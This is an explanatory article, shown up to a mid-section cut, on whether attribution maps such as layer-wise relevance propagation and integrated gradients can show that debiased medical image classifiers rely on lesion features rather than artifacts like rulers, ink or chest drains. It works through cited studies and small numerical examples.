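# Attribution maps as a check on debiased medical image classifiers: lesion features or imaging artifacts?

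## Imaging artifacts, shortcuts and debiased classifiers

A medical image classifier is a computer program that takes an image, such as a close-up of a mole or a chest X-ray, and returns a score for each possible diagnosis. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of images that already carry a diagnosis. Some of these networks turn out to base part of their output on things that are no part of the disease: a ruler beside the mole, a surgeon's ink, a metal tag in the corner of the X-ray. Such a thing is an artifact. Researchers have devised many ways to make a network depend on artifacts less, and these go by the name of debiasing. (In this use the word has nothing to do with fairness between groups of people.)

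Researchers often check whether debiasing worked by computing an attribution map, an image-sized array of scores for how much each region contributed to one prediction. Suppose the high scores are on the ruler before debiasing and on the mole afterwards. This suggests that the classifier now diagnoses from the mole, but the inference depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail on its own.

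### How a classifier learns

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, shrank every chest X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and fed the resulting grid of numbers into a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the image in successive layers. The network had 6,963,081 adjustable parameters and produced a probability for each of nine findings, including pneumonia.

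Training adjusts the parameters to reduce an average error. Zech and colleagues measured error with cross-entropy, a standard choice. If the network gives the correct answer probability p, the error on that image is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. For each small batch of images, the training procedure calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the average error, changes the parameters slightly, and然 moves on to the next batch.

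The cross-entropy error depends on the image only through p, so any change that raises p for the right diagnosis lowers the error, wherever in the image the information came from. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of training picks any feature that suffices to separate the classes in the training data. Once a simple feature is enough, there is little pressure to learn a harder one. If most training photographs of melanoma happen to contain a ruler, the classifier can reduce its training error by predicting melanoma when a ruler is present. A rule that uses an artifact because it correlates with the label in the training data is called a shortcut.

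### Artifacts in skin images and chest X-rays

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) lists seven artifacts in these pictures: dark corners, hair, the edges of a gel film, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. Most come from ordinary clinical work. Rulers show the size of the lesion, ink marks an area of interest, and a round lens leaves dark corners in a rectangular picture.

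Imaging artifacts are common. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) examined the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, a public dataset from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, and found dark corners or borders in 9,187, rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621.

An artifact becomes a shortcut by correlating with the diagnosis, so a rare artifact can do more harm than a common one. In the ISIC 2019 images, colourful band-aids tend to appear near benign lesions, and rulers and skin markers near malignant ones, according to Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) in *Ensuring medical AI safety*. It is less clear how strong these correlations are. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between lesion type and artifacts such as black frames and ruler marks. Bissoto, Valle and Avila annotated 3,466 images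 by hand and found only modest correlations for all seven of their artifacts. They suggest that a network might add up many weak cues, or that the shortcuts might instead be differences in equipment and procedure that no human would notice. They think the second explanation is more likely.

Chest X-rays also have artifacts. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the field to mark left or right, and its look varies from hospital to hospital. Pahde and colleagues note that in the public CheXpert dataset, pacemakers appear more often in X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart than in those of healthy patients. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so the presence of a drain usually means that somebody has already made the diagnosis.

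*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a network that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier would be most useful for patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet, and these patients have no drain. When Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on X-rays and reports, the gap was much smaller (0.840 against 0.812). But three of the five images they inspected by eye showed a drain despite being labelled "no drain", so the size of that gap is uncertain.

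### Three documented shortcuts

The clearest demonstration that an imaging artifact can mislead a classifier involves surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network already approved in Europe as a medical device on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, photographed with and without violet surgical pen markings. Specificity, the share of benign moles correctly classified as benign, fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it, raising the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. Because the lesions were the same, the ink must account for nearly all of the difference.

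The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, so the network still ranked most marked melanomas above most marked benign moles. The ink raised its scores, but it was still using lesion features, which shows that a classifier can use both a shortcut and lesion features. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, specificity rose to 97.2%, higher than on the unmarked moles, so cropping must have changed something besides the ink. They suspect that ink was over-represented among the melanomas in the training data.

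Zech and colleagues found that a network can use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut, one not tied to any single object in the image. They pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, with others from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Because these rates were so far apart, a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test images. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested within each hospital and 0.815 at a third site in Indiana.

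A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the test X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. The metal token was a strong cue but hardly a necessary one. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

They then resampled the patients to show that the pneumonia classifier exploited the difference. With 5% pneumonia at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled test set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too wide to be due to chance.

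The third case is the most surprising and the easiest to over-interpret. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) hid the lesion step by step. Their network reached an AUC of 0.863 with whole images from the ISIC archive. It reached 0.773 when they blacked out the lesion but left its outline, 0.771 when a black rectangle also hid the outline, and 0.711 when the rectangle covered about 70% of the picture. All-black images gave 0.50, the level expected by chance. On a separate set of 100 images with the lesions fully visible, 157 German dermatologists had scored 0.67.

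Bissoto and colleagues used covered images for both training and testing. This shows that the surroundings contain information about the diagnosis, but not how much of it an ordinary classifier would use with the lesion in view. Their claim that no clinical information remained is also a little strong, because the largest lesions were covered by larger rectangles, and melanomas tend to be large. In the reverse experiment, Bissoto, Valle and Avila replaced everything outside the lesion with an average background, trained again and still obtained 0.815.

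### Why test accuracy hides a shortcut

Developers normally evaluate a classifier by shuffling the image collection, training on most of it and testing on the rest. This can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training images, but it cannot reveal a shortcut, because shuffling leaves any correlation between rulers and melanoma in both the training and test images.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. It had learned position instead of shape, which tests on pictures with the original layout could not have revealed.

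*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes training data in which 75% of the pneumothorax images contain a chest drain. If 75% of the remaining images contain none, a rule that predicts pneumothorax when, and only when, there is a drain will be right about 75% of the time on any random sample of the data, without using any information from the lung. If the proportions are reversed in the test images, the same rule will be right only 25% of the time.

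Bissoto, Valle and Avila built skin image datasets called trap sets, in which artifacts are correlated with one diagnosis in training and the opposite one in the test. Their standard network did very well on validation images but scored an AUC of 0.526 on the trap test.

Debiasing is hard to judge from scores on an ordinary test set. A shortcut raises the score there, so a classifier that stops using it may well score lower, but botched debiasing would also lower the score. Researchers need other evidence that the change was an improvement. Attribution maps are attractive because they don't require new images from another hospital.

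### Ways to debias

Developers can debias a classifier by changing the data, for instance by removing or altering images that contain the artifact, and then retraining. They can also reweight groups of images so that the rarer ones, in which the usual link between artifact and diagnosis doesn't hold, count more in the average error. *SpurCon* (2026) is a weighted method that uses predicted artifact labels. Adversarial unlearning adds a second output that detects the artifact and trains the shared layers to make that detector fail. Other methods penalise explanations by increasing the error when attribution scores are high inside a mask drawn around the artifact. Others edit internal representations, typically by finding and removing the direction in the network's activations that represents an artifact such as a ruler.

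None of these methods is sure to work. Adversarial unlearning raised a small network's AUC on Bissoto, Valle and Avila's trap test from 0.447, slightly worse than chance, to 0.514, about chance. Pahde and colleagues also warn that where a network encodes an artifact together with a valid feature, suppressing one can harm the other.

### From a shifted map to a claim about diagnosis

Researchers assess a debiased classifier by comparing its attribution maps with those of the vanilla model, the same classifier without debiasing. They hope to conclude that the debiased classifier relies on lesion features, the visible properties of diseased tissue that a clinician would use to make the diagnosis. Drawing that conclusion from a shift in the maps takes four steps.

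1. The map shows what drives this model's output.
2. Artifact and lesion occupy different places in the image, so location tells them apart.
3. Less relevance on the artifact means less reliance on it.
4. Less reliance on this artifact means diagnosis from lesion features, and so better performance elsewhere.

Relevance, in step 3, is the score that the map assigns to a region, and a map by itself gives only relevance. Reliance is how much the classifier's output changes when somebody adds or removes the artifact and keeps everything else the same. Winkler and colleagues measured reliance when they inked the moles.

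Step 1 is harder than it sounds, because a network can detect something without using it. In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification*, Van Molle, De Strooper and colleagues (2018) found internal units of a skin classifier that responded to hair, rulers, gel and reflections, but noted that this did not establish a causal relation to the diagnosis. Attribution methods try to establish that relation in quite different ways.

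Step 2 works well for a band-aid at the edge of the picture, poorly for hair across a mole, and not at all for a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter. Nobody can outline the hospital signature that Zech and colleagues found, because it appears in most regions of the X-ray.

Step 3 is an inference from the map to the model's behaviour. Researchers often report artifact relevance as a share of the map's total, and that share can shrink even when the artifact's own score does not. If the mole's score doubles while the ruler's stays the same, the ruler's share falls, but removing the ruler may change the output as much as before.

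Step 4 assumes that nothing else is available to replace the artifact. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues point out in *MIMM-X* (2025) that several spurious correlations can coexist in one set of medical images. A classifier that no longer uses rulers may therefore still use ink. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews evidence that networks also exploit imaging cues that humans do not notice. Good performance at other hospitals does not guarantee that a classifier relies on lesion features either. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a classifier that detects drains could do well at many hospitals and still be of little use to patients who have not yet been treated, as Zech and colleagues observe of such shortcuts.

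## How layer-wise relevance propagation assigns a prediction to pixels

An attribution map is evidence about a classifier only if its scores have a definite connection to the classifier's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the classifier's score for one diagnosis among the pixels, so that their shares add up exactly or nearly to that score. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, for both neural networks and an older type of image classifier.

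### Passing a score back through the layers

A neural network computes its output layer by layer. Unit j multiplies the value xᵢ of each unit below it by a weight wᵢⱼ and adds up the products. Each product zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. The sum, zⱼ, usually also includes a constant called the bias. Most image classifiers then apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

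After the network has processed an image, LRP works backward from the output to the pixels. The user chooses a class, such as melanoma, and the network's raw score for that class, before any conversion to a probability, becomes the relevance of the output unit. LRP distributes that relevance among the units that fed the output unit, then repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a relevance. If a unit fed several others, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each of them.

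Bach and colleagues require the total to stay constant from layer to layer, a property known as conservation. If the melanoma score is 5, the pixels' relevances should add up to 5. This leaves open how each unit divides its relevance, and some ways of dividing it are useless. Bach and colleagues give an example in which every input receives the same sign as the prediction, so nothing in an image could ever count against the predicted class. Their basic rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions:

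Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

An input that supplied two thirds of a unit's sum gets two thirds of that unit's relevance. The bias gets a share too, so if it supplied 2 out of a sum of 10, a fifth of the unit's relevance never reaches the pixels. Conservation is therefore only approximate in most real networks.

### A network with two inputs

A very small network is enough to show the whole procedure. It has one input L for the lesion and one input A for the artifact, both equal to 1, and no biases:

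h₁ = ReLU(2L + A) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(3A − L) = 2

output = h₁ + h₂ = 5

The output unit starts with a relevance of 5. Its inputs h₁ and h₂ contributed 3 and 2, so they receive relevances of 3 and 2. The lesion supplied 2 of the 3 in h₁ and the artifact supplied 1, so h₁ passes 2 to the lesion and 1 to the artifact. In h₂, the lesion contributed −1 and the artifact 3, for a sum of 2, so the lesion gets (−1/2) × 2 = −1 and the artifact gets (3/2) × 2 = 3. Across both units, the lesion gets 2 − 1 = 1 and the artifact gets 1 + 3 = 4. The total is still 5, and the artifact has 80% of it.

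A quicker way to get these numbers is to multiply the value of each input by the output's gradient for that input. While both hidden units are active, the output equals (2L + A) + (3A − L) = L + 4A. The gradient, the rate at which the output rises with each input, is 1 for the lesion and 4 for the artifact. Both inputs equal 1, so the products are also 1 and 4.

The same holds for any ReLU network without biases. Write gⱼ for the gradient of the output with respect to unit j, and suppose that Rⱼ = xⱼgⱼ. This is true of the output unit, whose relevance is the score itself and whose gradient with respect to itself is 1. For an active ReLU unit xⱼ equals zⱼ, so the basic rule gives the units below it

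Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) zⱼgⱼ = xᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ = xᵢgᵢ

where the last step is the chain rule of calculus. Inactive units have no relevance and pass on no gradient. The equality therefore carries down through every layer to the pixels, and the basic rule amounts to gradient times input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) states the equivalence for ReLU networks in general. It survives biases as long as zⱼ includes them, although the pixels' relevances then no longer add up to the score.

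### Other rules

The basic rule is unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The sum zⱼ is then close to zero, and dividing by it produces enormous relevances of both signs. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The cost is that ε absorbs some relevance, and a very large ε absorbs all of it.

The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Writing z⁺ for a contribution if it is positive and for zero otherwise, the rule for a unit with a positive sum is

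Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γΣₖzₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule. As γ grows, negative contributions matter less and less.

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, with z⁻ for the negative ones:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α·zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖzₖⱼ⁺ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖzₖⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

*Playing the network backward* (2026) uses this convention. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and required α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign. With α = 2 and β = 1, the relevance of 2 in h₂ becomes 4 for the artifact and −2 for the lesion. The rule conserves relevance only in units that have both positive and negative contributions. In h₁, which has no negative contributions, it would turn a relevance of 3 into 6 unless the software treats such units separately.

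With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule discards negative contributions. In the example, h₁ still passes 2 to the lesion and 1 to the artifact, but h₂ now passes all of its relevance, 2, to the artifact. The lesion receives 2 in total and the artifact receives 3, or 60% of the relevance.

| Rule, applied in both layers | Lesion | Artifact | Total | Artifact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
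| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 77% |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5 | 75% |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5 | 68% |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 60% |

The network is the same in every row, so a researcher who mapped the vanilla model with the basic rule and the debiased model with alpha-1-beta-0 would report a fall in artifact relevance from 80% to 60% even if debiasing had changed nothing. The rule and its settings must therefore be the same before and after debiasing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices of this kind. For the epsilon rule, keeping the same ε is not quite enough, because its effect depends on its size relative to zⱼ. If retraining makes a network's activations smaller, the same ε will absorb more relevance.

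No row gives both the effect of removing the lesion and the effect of removing the artifact. Removing the artifact lowers h₁ to 2 and h₂ to 0, so the output drops by 3. Removing the lesion lowers the output by 1, from 5 to 4. The basic rule matches the lesion's effect but overstates the artifact's, because the gradient describes the network only at the current input, and h₂ switches off once A falls below one third. Alpha-1-beta-0 matches the artifact's effect but overstates the lesion's.

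The choice of rule may matter less for sorting images into groups, which is a much coarser use of the maps than reading off a percentage. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, tried four variants for this purpose on a skin lesion classifier and found similar results with each.

One further rule is for pixels, which have a fixed range, such as 0 for black to 1 for white. Under the basic rule a pixel with the value 0 always gets zero relevance, however much the network depends on that pixel being dark. (Developers usually rescale the pixel values first, in which case the neglected shade may be a mid-grey instead of black.) The rule for bounded inputs, called zᴮ, compares each pixel with the value in its range that would have contributed least. If m is the minimum and M the maximum,

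Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − m·wᵢⱼ⁺ − M·wᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ − m·wₖⱼ⁺ − M·wₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

The numerator is wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − m) for a positive weight and |wᵢⱼ|(M − xᵢ) for a negative weight, so it is never negative. A black corner can now receive relevance through its negative weights, which makes this rule better suited than the basic one to dark artifacts.

### Evidence for and against a class

Positive relevance marks pixels that raised the chosen score, and negative relevance marks pixels that lowered it. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on handwritten digits. When they showed it a 2 and computed the map for the class "6", the lower part of the digit had strongly positive relevance, since a 6 has ink there too. The arc at the top had strongly negative relevance, and the score for "6" was negative overall. The same paper has an early example of a suspicious background, in which blue sky seemed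 to count as evidence for an aeroplane.

Negative scores complicate statements about shares of relevance. If the output of the two-input network were h₂ alone, the basic rule would give −1 to the lesion and 3 to the artifact, so the artifact's share of the total would be 150%. Researchers who report artifact relevance as a percentage have to decide how to handle negative scores, for example by dropping them or taking absolute values.

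A map for a single class can also miss an artifact. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so a ruler can cause a melanoma diagnosis by lowering the "benign" score without changing the melanoma score. The ruler then has no relevance in the melanoma map. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) point out this problem in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* and warn that passing all the class scores back together does not solve it, because positive relevance from one class can cancel negative relevance from another.

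One remedy is to start the propagation from the log-odds of the class, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is its predicted probability. With two classes, this equals the difference between their scores, so an artifact that lowers the competing score shows up as positive relevance. Maps of only the winning class score can miss such an artifact, so a clean background in them is weaker evidence that the classifier ignores artifacts.

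### Why the rule changes from layer to layer

Practitioners usually apply different rules to different layers of a network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle layers and the zᴮ rule near the input. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) reports that researchers have suggested a combination like this as "best practice" for deep convolutional networks.

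Different layers call for different propagation rules. Near the output, the network compares evidence for different classes, and a rule that keeps both positive and negative contributions preserves the difference between them. Closer to the input, gradients become erratic as the number of layers grows, so gradient times input looks like noise. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, describe the gamma rule as standard practice against this problem, because it dampens contributions that cancel one another. At the input, the zᴮ rule accounts for the limited range of pixel values. Some practitioners instead use a flat rule, which spreads each unit's relevance evenly over all its inputs and so produces a coarser map.

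The best settings also depend on the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. If debiasing changes the architecture as well as the training, the same settings may suit one model better than the other, but using different settings for each would make their shares incomparable. Reporting the shift under several settings would at least show whether it depends on them.

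### Maps that hardly depend on the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows a more serious defect in some of these rules. Under alpha-1-beta-0, the map can become almost independent of the network's later layers, which determine the diagnosis.

The two-input network shows how this happens. Under alpha-1-beta-0, h₁ passes a third of its relevance to the artifact and h₂ passes all of it, so the artifact's share must lie between 33% and 100%, whatever the layers above do. Adding a layer with one unit that divides its relevance between h₁ and h₂ in the ratio 3 to 1, and another that divides it 1 to 3, narrows the range to between 50% and 83%. A second such layer narrows it to between 58% and 75%. Each added layer averages the shares from the layer below, so after enough layers the artifact's share is practically fixed, regardless of the class score.

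Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Using alpha-1-beta-0 in every layer amounts to multiplying a chain of matrices with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every input vector into a multiple of the same output vector. The choice of class can then change the overall scale of the map but not its pattern. The basic rule avoids this problem because its negative contributions prevent the product from converging to rank one, and because it is equivalent to gradient times input.

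They tested the prediction on 200 images with each of three networks, a small six-layer one and the standard VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replaced the relevance at the top with random numbers and passed these down through the network. Under most of the modified rules, different random starts produced nearly the same map, though the basic rule was an exception. On VGG-16, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule produced practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" from the same photograph.

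LRP's developers had also noticed that some rules separate classes poorly, so they mix rules. Binder and Samek, two of the method's inventors, helped propose the combination described above and reported that it separated classes better. Sixt and colleagues tested that combination and found that it only partly solved the problem. On VGG-16, the later layers could now make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker, but they could not change which details stood out within a region. On ResNet-50, which has a single dense layer at the top and convolutions everywhere else, the convergence remained. Subtracting the map of the competing classes did not remove it either.

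The defect can cause errors in both directions when a map is used to check debiasing. If a developer debiases a classifier by retraining its last layers, an alpha-1-beta-0 map may still highlight the ruler after the classifier has stopped using it. If the retraining reaches the early layers, the map may change for reasons largely unrelated to the diagnosis. Rulers also have many sharp edges, and Sixt and colleagues found that the affected methods tend to highlight such low-level features.

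Such maps can still be useful despite this defect. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that these methods have successfully detected spurious correlations. It proposes that their maps represent the input information a network used, rather than a score for each input. If so, a bright ruler in a map is a good reason to investigate, but the percentage of relevance on the ruler means little.

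### Vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from the others. The network calculates the weights from the image by comparing a "query" computed from one token with "keys" computed from the others. A function called softmax then turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights are S = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) and the output is SV, where Q, K and V hold the queries, the keys and the information to be averaged, and d is the length of a key.

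The earlier rules assume that weights are fixed and only the inputs vary. In the product SV, both factors depend on the image, and Achtibat and colleagues prove that applying the epsilon rule to each factor separately would double the total relevance. Layer normalisation, which rescales every token by its own spread, causes more trouble. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation as the main reasons for unreliable maps. It treats the attention weights and the scaling factors as constants and sends relevance only through V. This is stable, but the queries and keys get no relevance, so the map leaves out how the network computed its attention to each patch.

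AttnLRP includes that part. In the product SV it gives half of the relevance to each factor, which restores the correct total. It passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged. For the softmax it uses a linear approximation. If xᵢ is an input to the softmax, sᵢ the corresponding output and R′ᵢ the relevance arriving at that output, then

Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

Some relevance disappears at this step. Achtibat and colleagues think it should, because a softmax with N inputs returns 1/N for each input even when all of them are zero, and no input is responsible for that 1/N.

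They then compared methods on 3,200 ImageNet photographs by deleting patches in order of relevance and recording how far the class score fell. A larger drop means the map ranked the patches better.

| Method on the transformer ViT-B-16 | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Attention held constant, epsilon rule | 2.53 |
| Attention held constant, gamma rule | 6.06 |
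| AttnLRP, with gamma rule | 6.19 |

Adding relevance for the attention weights made very little difference here. Switching the ordinary layers from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule more than doubled the score. Achtibat and colleagues say γ needs tuning for each model and dataset, but tuning it separately for the vanilla and debiased models would bring back the problem in the two-input example.

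Papers from 2025 and 2026 extend LRP to more architectures and question AttnLRP's softmax step. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the LRP rules to the record of operations that deep learning software already keeps, so a new architecture needs no special code. Transformers use positional encoding, a set of numbers that represent where each patch sits. Earlier versions of LRP left out the relevance of these numbers, and *Revisiting LRP* adds it. This could matter for hospital tags and dark corners, since a network might use their position as well as their appearance.

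Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, found that 0.29 of the total relevance remained after AttnLRP's softmax step, against 0.82 when they held the attention weights constant. They conclude that the AttnLRP map is a contrast-enhanced picture and no longer a division of the score. However, AttnLRP located objects better on ViT-B than the constant-weight version did, so neither is best in every respect. The missing relevance is a concern when measuring the share assigned to artifacts, because lesion and artifact may lose different fractions.

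Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to small windows, although the method has no rules for some of these operations. The relevance at the input added up to zero on four of the networks and to 3.08 times the score on the fifth. Yet the pixel with the highest relevance still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of the images. A map can therefore look convincing even when its values are meaningless. The test was also easy because the objects were large and centred, as lesions usually are in skin photographs.

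HiLRP breaks attention into four kinds of operation and applies one conserving rule to each. It avoids the collapse, but the relevance that reaches the pixels is still only 0.13 to 0.77 of the score, depending on the network. The location of the maximum also depends on γ, which the theory does not determine. Anyone who reports artifact shares for a transformer should say what fraction of the score reached the pixels, because a map can have a bright spot in the right place even when most of the score is missing.

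### Reading relevance inside the network

LRP calculates a relevance score for every unit as it works back from the prediction to the pixels, so a researcher can stop at an intermediate layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP this way to identify which attention heads, the parallel attention units within a layer, mattered most in a transformer. HiLRP produces a separate map for each stage of a network from a single backward pass.

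In the two-input network, h₂ responds mainly to the artifact and receives 2 of the 5 units of relevance, or 40%. This share is the same under every rule in the table because both hidden units contribute positively to the output and the rules differ only in how they treat negative contributions. Reading relevance at the hidden layer rather than at the input therefore depends less on the choice of rule, but the researcher has to know what each hidden unit represents. The 40% is not the artifact's share of the score, since a third of h₁ also comes from the artifact.

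Internal relevance can also help show whether the ruler and hair units that Van Molle and colleagues found in a skin classifier affect its diagnosis. High relevance suggests that a unit does, and switching the unit off can test this.

Achtibat and colleagues tried such an intervention on a small language model, Phi-1.5, which completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a unit that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and amplified another unit associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that the units AttnLRP finds can steer the output, but not how much the "cold" unit contributed to the original answer, because they changed two units at once and pushed one of them far beyond its normal activity. A test on a skin classifier would be more informative if it switched off only the ruler unit and compared the change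 in the melanoma score with the relevance LRP had assigned to that unit.

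## How gradient, class-activation and perturbation maps differ

LRP is one of several ways to compute an attribution map. Some methods measure how a tiny change to a pixel would affect the prediction, while others divide the difference in prediction between the image and a baseline image among the pixels. Others identify which coarse regions of the last layer support the class, or test how the prediction changes when part of the image is removed. Because these methods measure different things, two of them can give a ruler in the image very different scores without either being wrong.

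### The plain gradient

The simplest map gives each pixel the slope of the class score f at the current image:

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the two-input network, the slope is 1 for the lesion and 4 for the artifact. A slope can mislead because it describes only the effect of very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero. A ruler may likewise raise a classifier's melanoma score even though making the ruler slightly fainter would not change the score.

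Gradient maps often drop the gradient's sign as well, so a ruler that lowers the melanoma score looks the same as one that raises it. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) summed the gradient's absolute values across each pixel's three colour channels, a common choice.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to get around flat regions. The user picks a baseline image x′ that stands for "nothing there", such as an all-black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the change in the pixel:

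IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference, and they recommend checking the total.

In the two-input network with an all-zero baseline, both hidden units stay active along the whole path. The gradients remain 1 and 4, so the lesion gets 1 and the artifact gets 4. If the baseline already contains the artifact (L = 0, A = 1), the artifact doesn't change along the path, so it gets 0, and the lesion still gets 1. The network hasn't changed, and removing the artifact would still lower its output by 3. The only warning is that the baseline itself scores 4 out of 5, so the map accounts for only the last point.

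A baseline with the lesion but without the artifact (L = 1, A = 0) gives the opposite result. The gradient for A is 1 until h₂ switches on at A = 1/3 and 4 after that, for an average of 3. The artifact gets 3 and the lesion gets 0. By completeness, the artifact's attribution must equal the effect of removing it, because nothing else differs between the two images. This baseline is the most informative one for studying a single artifact, but anyone who has such an image can get the same number by subtracting one score from the other.

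Integrated gradients have an advantage over LRP for comparing two networks because they depend only on the function each network computes. LRP can give different maps for two networks with identical outputs on every image. Retraining changes a network's internals, so its LRP maps might change even where its outputs do not.

Integrated gradients can still miss an artifact completely. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁. If x₁ is the lesion and x₂ the ruler, the ruler gets no attribution, even though removing it would reduce the output to zero. The Shapley value, described below, attributes half the output to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

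### Dark corners under a black baseline

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gives any pixel that matches the baseline a score of zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that, with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph are not highlighted.

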